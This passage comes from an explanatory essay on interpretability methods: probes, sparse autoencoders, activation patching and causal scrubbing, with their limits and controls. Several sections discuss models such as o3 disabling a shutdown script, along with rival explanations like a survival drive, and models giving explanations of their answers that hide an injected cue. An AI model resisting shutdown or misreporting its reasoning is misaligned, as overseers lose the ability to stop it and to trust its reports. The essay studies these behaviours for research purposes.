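| The machine shuts down with one problem left, compared with five left | No difference | Resists more with one left | No difference |

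Changing the timing is necessary because the other two versions cannot distinguish a drive to finish from uncertainty. The instructions are equally unclear throughout the session, so uncertainty should have about the same effect at any point, whereas a drive to finish should produce more resistance as the task nears completion. Biyani and colleagues found a rise of this kind on their programming tasks, where non-compliance went from 0.3 per cent early in the sessions to 1.2 per cent near the end. On the command-line tasks, it peaked in the middle and then fell.

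The first version works only if the model cares about the problems being solved and believes the other model will finish them. A model that wants to be marked on its own answers would still resist, and would look as if it wanted to survive. So the notice should also say that the model's answers so far have been submitted and will count in full. A model acting out an AI's fear of death would give the same results as one with a real survival drive. Placing the test inside recordings of real work, as Biyani and colleagues did, might make such acting less likely. With a model like o3, which resisted in most runs without an instruction, a hundred runs of each version would be plenty. If a newer model resisted in only 4 per cent of runs, the researchers would need about 420 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent.

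## What probes and other readings of a model's activations can show

Some explanations of shutdown resistance differ on how the model interpreted the notice. A model that mistook it for part of a puzzle was presumably in a different internal state from one that expected the machine to switch off, even if both disabled the script. An investigator with the weights can look for that difference in the model's activations.

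### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. For this case, an investigator could write 1,000 prompts containing a shutdown notice, half making clear that the shutdown is real and half that it is part of a game. They run the model on each prompt and record its activations at one point in the network as a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the shutdown as real if the total is above zero (*w*·*h* + *b* > 0). The investigator adjusts the weights to fit the labels on most of the prompts, then measures the probe's accuracy on the rest.

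High accuracy on the unseen prompts means that the activations contain information that separates the two groups and that a weighted sum can extract. That information might reflect how the model represents the shutdown, or only a difference in wording, such as the word "game" appearing in half the prompts.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the `randomNum` case, Gemma's activations almost certainly encode that a parameter is called `max`, because the word is in the prompt. A probe for this would succeed whether the name or bad arithmetic caused the error, so its success would give a likelihood ratio of about 1 between those explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which probes recovered properties that a network had inherited from its representation of the input words but did not use.

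### Whether the probe did the work itself

A probe can also score well by learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. At the time, researchers were using probes to argue that language models had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang tested such probes on ELMo, an early language model, by having them label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

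They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. "Dog" might always have tag 17. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
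| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A hidden layer is an extra stage of computation between the activations and the answer. The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the one with 1,000 units could learn almost any set of tags, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of parts of a network. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

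Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that real language doesn't behave like the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probed model was random instead of trained. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so subtracting it does not cleanly remove the probe's contribution. Low selectivity is best read as inconclusive, which is also how *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats it.

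Researchers now tend to design the control around the particular shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations which states would lead to success. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is a matched control, a comparison that keeps everything about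 a test the same except the factor named in the explanation. For the shutdown probe, the equivalent would be to use the same vocabulary in the real and pretend prompts.

### Three newer readers

A probe answers only the question its builder thought of. Three newer tools give the investigator something more open-ended to read.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool Anthropic used on the search-results transcript, approximates an activation *x* as a weighted sum of directions called features, *x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …, where most of the weights *z* are zero. It learns these features in training, without anyone specifying them in advance. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the total size of the weights, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each activation with few features. An autoencoder for a small model such as Gemma-2-2B may have 73,728 features, of which at most a few hundred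 are active at once.

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of answering questions about a hidden system prompt, classifying texts (is this review positive?) and guessing the words just before or after the recorded activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an investigator who already has the transcript learns nothing new.

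A natural-language autoencoder consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two models together and rewarded them for accurate rebuilding. This tool was used in the four case studies whose causes Claude models could mostly guess without it. The descriptions read as plausible interpretations, and by the researchers' own measures they became more informative during training. But the training rewards descriptions that help with rebuilding, and these aren't necessarily true.

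### Do the readings help to predict anything?

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE, the pipeline that tests explanations by editing prompts, to compare the three tools on the same questions. They gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred, for example that renaming Gemma's parameters would change how often it misstated the range. The agent had to estimate the probability that the claim was true. One version of the agent saw only the transcript. The others could also query one of the tools up to five times, and an answer from the sparse autoencoder or the natural-language autoencoder could cover 32 positions in the text. Earlier experiments had established which claims were true, and the false ones were edits that an investigator had thought promising enough to try.

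On 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, the agent with only the transcript had an AUROC of 0.814 at ranking true claims above false ones. No tool improved on this. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of queries and positions, the change in AUROC was always between −0.012 and +0.004, with a 95 per cent confidence interval that included zero. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with two of them. Its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with the sparse autoencoder and to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, and it found no improvement.

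To see why, they examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, but they contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 claims (0.6 per cent). Checking the descriptions at every position in the transcript, not just where the agent had looked, raised this to 1.2 per cent.

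Vaguer clues were common. A judge that didn't know the answers found at least one clue supporting the claim for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. A clue was therefore weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. It was also mostly evidence the agent already had, since adding the clues to the prediction from the transcript changed the AUROC by 0.001.

The agent did use what it read, and sometimes this helped. In an earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The agent had to predict whether Gemma would change its answer if the prompt said that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. The descriptions contained nothing about which models can generate text, so the agent correctly inferred that the reminder would make no difference.

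The same inference failed in another case. Asked to introduce a tabloid story titled "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote about the actor's secret charity work. The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show. The agent concluded from this that the word didn't matter, but changing "Crew" to "Fans" removed the charity story. In the Twitch case, the descriptions at "xqc" were about famous streamers and led the agent away from the real cause, which was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The agent had been closer to the right answer when it had only the transcript.

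Across the whole test, more than 80 per cent of the changes that the natural-language autoencoder caused in the agent's verdicts were towards "this edit will have no effect". The agent's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on claims where the edit had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 per cent where it didn't. The agent probably often assumed that a cause missing from the descriptions was also missing from the model.

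Karvonen and colleagues note limits to this result. They let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. All three tools work from activations, so they could miss a causal relationship that is visible only in the weights, or one that is in the activations in a form they don't extract. The same kinds of tools have also helped auditors find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model, where the planted content stands out.

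The behaviours in the test also had causes that a clean edit to the prompt could expose, so anyone able to sample from Gemma could have run the edit instead of using a tool. People most want these tools for cases with no clean edit, such as when a model may suspect it is being tested but never writes this down. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the checkable cases as a bad sign for the uncheckable ones. One could reply that the tools might add more when the transcript doesn't reveal the cause, as it already does in the checkable cases. This is unconfirmed so far, because nobody can check the tools' answers in the uncheckable cases.

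### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time reported that some brain regions predicted the emotions shown, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

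A probe can learn to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activations of a random network. Such a network scrambles its input but usually doesn't erase it, so a review containing "awful" still produces different activations from one containing "superb". The probe's accuracy can then be mistaken for evidence of what the network has learned.

The researchers tested their remedy on BERT, an older language model from Google, by comparing it with 20 copies that had random weights. For each network, they trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. With only 20 copies the *p*-value can't go below 1 in 21, or 0.048, so a layer could pass at the usual 5 per cent level only by beating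 all of them. The real BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers, and a larger study might confirm it.

Other findings held up in the comparison with random networks. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In Pythia, another language model, the final layers held more information about the locations of places than did networks with the same word representations and random weights everywhere else. The second baseline is more useful because it accounts for what a probe could learn from the word representations alone.

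The researchers call the random-network test "a very low bar", and think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same observations. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. An investigator first states which questions about the model the explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure a wrong answer. The estimate is the allowed explanation with the smallest average error. If two tie, the questions weren't enough to choose between them, and the investigator should report that uncertainty instead of picking one.

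Whether the results can separate rival explanations depends mostly on the choice of questions. For example, names and arithmetic could explain Gemma's error equally well until the list includes a question about the renamed code.

### Attempts to refute features

In 2026 several groups raised similar doubts about sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many sparse autoencoders could find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. All four still reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, which researchers often take as a sign of success. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found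 the same gap between reconstruction and feature recovery on larger artificial data, where one design improved its reconstruction without learning the real features.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real activations while holding parts of the autoencoders at or near random values. These did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on standard measures, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a model could explain the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features matched known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model. However, one of the restricted designs let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed at 0.8 or more. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature. So the result is better evidence that the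 standard measures are weak than that ordinary autoencoders find nothing.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two explanations of why some features are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Earlier researchers had interpreted such features as part of how the model reasons. The obvious rival explanation is that they respond to words common in reasoning text, such as "wait" or "let". Ma and colleagues took the 100 most promising features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became significantly more active.

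Ma and colleagues then used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test the features that had passed. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting, wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. All 248 features they analysed this way failed the test. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

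The test was hard to pass because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each type, so a feature that tracked reasoning fairly well, but not perfectly, could fail. Ma and colleagues accept that a model might represent reasoning across many features at once, or in features that mix it with particular phrases. Their result is still relevant to cases like Anthropic's search-results transcript, where the evidence included a feature labelled "ignoring prompt injections". That label is also a hypothesis, which an investigator could test by putting the typical vocabulary of such attacks into harmless text and seeing whether the feature becomes active.

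### Which rivals a reading can separate

Reading a model's activations can help when explanations disagree about whether, or when, the model had some piece of information. In the rhyming couplet, a candidate rhyme was already present at the end of the first line, which is strong evidence against the explanation that the model looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second. In the calculator case, finding the right answer in the activations before the calculator's output arrived would count against the explanation that the model worked it out only after noticing an error. A flexible probe might do a simple sum by itself, so this test would need a simple probe and a suitable control.

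Failing to find information with a probe is weaker evidence than finding it, because the model may hold the information in a form that the probe can't extract, as the "Crew" example suggests. The investigator needs a positive control, such as showing that the same probe finds the information in prompts where the model plainly has it.

A reading can't separate explanations that differ only in how the model uses what it represents. Suppose the shutdown probe outputs "real" in 90 per cent of runs where a model believes the notice, and in 20 per cent of runs where it thinks the notice is part of a puzzle. If the probe outputs "real" for o3, the odds against the puzzle explanation rise by a factor of 4.5. But a drive to survive and a drive to finish the task both require the model to recognise a real shutdown. Both predict "real" 90 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio between them is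 1, however good the probe. To tell them apart, the investigator has to change something inside the model and see whether it still disables the script.

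## What ablating or patching a model's components can show

The simplest way to change something inside a model is ablation, in which an investigator neutralises one component and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Current language models consist of many layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position.

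Researchers usually report the effect of ablating or patching a component as an average over many inputs. Suppose a model disables the shutdown script in 80 per cent of runs. Ablating one attention head lowers this to 20 per cent, while ablating any other head makes little difference. The head is clearly important, but it might help the model to read the shutdown notice, write commands or give weight to its own survival, and losing any of these abilities would reduce the sabotage. A drive to survive, a drive to finish the task and uncertainty about which instruction takes priority all predict that some heads will have large effects, so the averages rank the components but leave the likelihood ratio between these explanations near 1.

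An average can also hide the pattern that would distinguish the explanations. Ablating one head might lower the sabotage rate from 80 to 60 per cent on every prompt. Ablating another might lower it from 80 per cent to zero on a quarter of the prompts and leave the rest unchanged, which also gives an average of 60 per cent. If those are the prompts that threaten to delete the model, the second result is evidence for a survival drive, or at least for a special response to threats. The investigator should therefore decide in advance for which groups of prompts the explanations predict different effects, and report the effect for each group.

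### What to put in the component's place

Later components still need input, so the investigator has to replace the ablated component's activations with something. Zero ablation replaces them with zeros, mean ablation with their average over many inputs, and resampling ablation with the component's activations on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value can change the result. If a component's output always lies between 8 and 12, replacing it with zero gives later components an input they have never received from it, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Replacing it with the average, 10, is safer. But a component that outputs either 0 or 20 may also average 10, a value it never produces.

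*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues for resampling. Researchers who claim that a component doesn't matter usually mean that its output carries no information the behaviour depends on, not that the model could do without any output there. Resampling tests the first claim because the output keeps its usual range of values and loses only its connection to the current input.

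### When other components take over

A model can also compensate for an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a well-studied case. A model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", using certain attention heads that copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablated one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little copied the name instead. In one experiment, the other components made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

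Self-repair can reverse the ranking of two heads by importance. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose one head adds 2 to the logit for "Mary", and backup heads restore 1.4 when it is missing. Ablating that head will lower the logit by only 0.6. Ablating a head that adds 1 and has no backup will lower it by 1, so the second head will look more important.

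This makes it risky to rule out an explanation just because an ablation had little effect. Similarly, removing any one of several reasons barely changed how often Kimi K2.5 warned about the surveillance company. The investigator can ablate a head together with its backups, but first has to identify the backups.

### Activation patching

Ablating a component removes everything it contributes. In activation patching, the investigator replaces its activations with ones from a carefully chosen second prompt, so that only some of the information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of finding where a model handles the location of a landmark:

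1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the landmark, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt).
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwriting the activations of one component with the saved ones.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean one, then repeat for the other components.

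A common measure of the output is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Researchers normalise this difference to make results comparable, and Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* gives the formula as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted). If the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after patching, the score is (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75, so the patch closed three-quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean values. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

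The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between the Colosseum and the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, but misses those that work the same way for any landmark, such as components that recognise a question about place. To find where the model represents the language of the prompt, an investigator would patch from an Italian version of the same sentence.

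A patch also has the same confounds as the pair of prompts it uses. An investigator could copy Gemma's activations from the run with `max` and `min` into the run with `a` and `b`, and see which ones restore the `randomNum` error. That might show where in the model the names have their effect, but not whether they mislead Gemma by suggesting a range or by evoking the recipe, because the two prompts differ in both respects.

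What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two can disagree, using an imaginary circuit in which the behaviour depends on components A and B.

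| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | Behaviour breaks |
| Either is enough | Behaviour returns | No effect |

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for people without specialist training, gives the usual interpretation that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The table shows that this can be wrong. In a circuit that needs both A and B, denoising A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. An investigator should therefore patch in both directions before ruling out an explanation that names A.

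Path patching, a finer version of the method, can distinguish between two accounts of how components are connected. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A as a whole gives the same result in both cases. With path patching, the investigator changes only what A sends to one particular target. If changing only what A sends directly to the output alters the behaviour, the first account is wrong.

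### Whether Claude plans its rhymes

An experiment of this general kind, on a model in public use, tested two explanations of the rhyming couplet that the researchers had stated in advance. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model might have improvised, writing word by word and looking for a suitable rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have planned, choosing a rhyme before starting the line and writing towards it. The researchers expected improvisation and set out to demonstrate it.

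In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for part of Claude, using 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. They used it to trace what had contributed to Claude writing "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. They altered these features in Claude itself to check that it used them.

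Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made Claude end the line with "habit" instead, and also changed the words leading up to the ending. If Claude had been improvising, changing the features there should have had little influence on the middle of the line. Of the positions tested, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

The success rate comes from a second intervention, in which Lindsey and colleagues injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, or 35 out of 50 if they tried both words in every poem. The count may include near-synonyms, because one of the successes they list ended with "hare" after they injected "rabbit".

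Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence for planning than injecting a word, because it interferes with a word that Claude came up with itself. Injecting a word shows that Claude can write towards a word someone else has put there, but a model that normally improvised might manage this too. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their tool missed the features in the other poems or Claude doesn't always plan. The experiment ruled out the claim that Claude always improvises, but didn't establish how often it improvises.

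Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment, because the weights are private. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) tested 23 open models with a simpler method. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they took its average activation at the end of lines rhyming with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick". They then added this difference, multiplied by 1.5, to the activation at the end of a new first line. All but the models worst at rhyming then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct rhyme.

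That result alone doesn't rule out improvisation. In most of the models, the steering worked at the last word of the first line but not at the line break. It may have changed only the model's record of how the first line ended, and a model that improvised by using that record at the end of the second line would also have switched rhymes. But only a model that planned ahead would choose the words in between to suit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in the remaining text indicated that the word should rhyme. Lines written under steering led towards the new rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines led towards the original one.

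The steering might have changed the poem's subject as well as its rhyme, since lines ending in "night" or "light" probably mention the sky more than most. A steered line could then lead naturally to "light" without the model planning it. Maar and colleagues avoided this problem in an experiment on answering questions. They steered models from an answer such as "eye" to one such as "heart", and the models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before reaching the noun. The choice of article depends on the next word's first sound, not its subject.

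Maar and colleagues also used activation patching to find how one model, Gemma2 9B, carried out the plan. In one couplet, the model preferred to end the second line with "every trick", but under steering it preferred "sun and rain". The logit difference between the two endings was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. They then ran the model without steering, but replaced the activations of two attention heads with those from the steered run. The difference rose to 4.61. If the steered run is treated as the clean one, the normalised score is (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 0.89. The odds went from about 13 to 1 in favour of "every trick" to about 100 to 1 in favour of "sun and rain". Across the four couplets they analysed this way, the two heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering.

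### Comparing an effect with a matched control

An intervention can have the predicted effect for reasons unrelated to the explanation, since almost any large enough change to a model's activations will alter its output. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes measuring an intervention's specificity, which is its effect minus that of a matched control. The control should use the same procedure at the same place in the model, but without the information that, according to the explanation, produces the behaviour.

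Eftekharizadeh applied this to a model's explanations of its own answers. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions preceded by the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points. He then asked the models why they had chosen X, and only 0.4 to 6.4 per cent of these three models' explanations mentioned the expert. The text looks the same whether the model ignored the expert's opinion while writing the explanation and made up a story to fit the answer, or used the opinion without mentioning it.

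He tried three methods of showing that the model used the opinion. In the first, he ranked components by the effect of ablating or patching them and checked whether a few accounted for most of the total effect. When the models explained their answers, the top-ranked components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as randomly chosen components of the same kind, but he required at least twice as much. The effect was also too small compared with its variation to pass his second check.

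In the second, he copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained, and the model's output changed by 0.194 on his scale. When he instead copied activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option, the output changed by 0.189. Almost all the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained, so the 0.194 change is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the original decision.

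The third method was the most convincing at first. Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that represented which option the expert had named. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the directions he recovered accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how activations changed on unseen questions (R² = 0.95). He then erased the activation's component along the relevant direction and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved towards what they would have been if the expert had named the other option. This erasure had an effect of 0.0028 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's opinion.

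He compared this with two controls. The first was a random direction, chosen to match the typical spread of the model's activations, and the recovered direction had a clearly larger effect. For the second, he scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named and fitted directions to them with the same procedure. These directions couldn't represent the expert's choice, but they reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, leaving a specificity of only about 0.0007 to 0.0011. This failed the rule he had fixed in advance, which required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its confidence interval.

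The scrambled directions serve as a control here, as random tags do in testing a probe. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. Eftekharizadeh therefore calls the comparison a stress test, not a way of completely isolating the expert's choice.

One result passed, in a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. He replaced the activation along the recovered direction with the value it would have had if the expert had named the other option. The effect was 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075), which beat both controls under his rule. However, the replacement changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control did and about twelve times as much as the random one, and a larger edit might have had a larger effect whatever it represented. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled control that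 produced 37 per cent of the effect with an edit 37 per cent as large would match the replacement's effect at equal size.

The result has a second problem. The model always had to explain the answer X, so changing the expert's choice to another option also made the expert disagree with the model. The effect might come from this disagreement rather than from the particular option named. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass without changing his rule, but does not claim that it shows the model using the expert's opinion.

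As he also stresses, the failures don't show that the explanations ignored the opinion. He intervened at the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to recover, which was very early in the network, and the model may use the information elsewhere or in another form. The interventions also had less than 0.3 per cent of the effect of changing the opinion in the prompt, so the method may have been too weak to detect anything.

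By his standard, the strongest part of the rhyme experiment is that "rabbit" and "green" produced different endings. A general disturbance at the line break would not have produced the particular word the researchers injected. Someone looking for a survival drive would need a similar comparison. They could fit one direction to prompts that threaten the model and another to the same prompts with the labels scrambled. They could then erase each direction separately, with edits of equal size, and see whether only the first erasure reduces sabotage of the shutdown script.

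### Testing a whole mechanism

The methods so far test one step at a time, but a mechanistic explanation usually describes several steps and how they fit together. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test the whole explanation at once. An explanation of what a component computes implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. Causal scrubbing swaps those activations and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

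In Redwood Research's example, a small network receives three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, a later component combines the answers, and component C does nothing relevant. The first number is above 3 in both the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation from the second run should work equally well in the first. C's activation could come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes such swaps throughout the network, choosing at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. A score of 100 per cent means the network performs as well as it did before the swaps, and zero means it does no better than it would if the correct answers were shuffled.

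Redwood Research tried this on a small model that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Hypotheses about parts of the mechanism scored 88 and 84 per cent, and a more complete hypothesis combining them scored 72 per cent. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonable but wrong in some details. They also tested a well-known explanation of how a two-layer model repeats patterns, in which the model predicts that B will follow A if it did so earlier in the text. The simple version of this explanation scored 35 per cent, and a version that allowed for several more routes by which information could travel scored 86 per cent.

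Comparing the scores of rival mechanisms is fair only if the hypotheses are about equally specific. A vague hypothesis permits fewer swaps than a precise one, so it has fewer chances to fail. For example, a hypothesis that treated every detail of the input as important would permit no swaps between different inputs, so it would score 100 per cent even though it explained nothing.

Causal scrubbing also can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every function in the test set with parameters called `max` and `min` also used the familiar recipe, the method couldn't show whether a component detected the names or the recipe.

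Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that its main contribution had been negative results. He said it had shown that the popular account of how models repeat patterns was too simple, and had helped persuade his group to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and suggested judging interpretability by whether it helps with practical tasks. Another researcher replied that a published explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up well when he ran a similar test on it.

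### Several mechanisms can pass the same tests

Even a perfect score may not single out one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network might, for example, check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the answers. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These are rival explanations because they involve different intermediate steps.

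Méloux and colleagues searched using the two main strategies that researchers use on larger models. One is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps.

The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that carry it out. The test is a form of activation patching. The researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, patches the corresponding neurons in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed, and the researchers found 159 ways of matching them to the network with perfect scores.

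The count includes explanations that propose the same algorithm in different neurons, so the number of distinct algorithms is much smaller. XOR is also an easy test to pass because it has only four input combinations. Training networks on several logical functions at once reduced the number of valid explanations, though only up to four functions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

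One could argue that uniqueness doesn't matter if each explanation predicts the network's behaviour and lets someone control it. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this point. Makelov and colleagues had warned that a patch can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues defended the method partly by answering that their explanation still predicted and controlled the behaviour. Physicists accept something similar when they use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions.

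This reply is more convincing for some questions than for others. Someone who only wants to stop Gemma's `randomNum` error can use any explanation that correctly predicts which change will work. But someone asking whether a model sabotages a shutdown in order to survive wants to know what it will do in untested situations, where two explanations that have agreed so far may predict different behaviour.

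Another reply is that a further requirement could rule out some of the competing explanations. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues think stricter conditions from the theory of causal abstraction might help, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out, but they also accept that a unique explanation may sometimes be unattainable. Geiger (2025) uses causal abstraction to describe patching, circuit analysis and causal scrubbing in common terms.

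A network with a handful of neurons is very different from a language model, so the problem might disappear at larger scales. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but say that someone would have to demonstrate it. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

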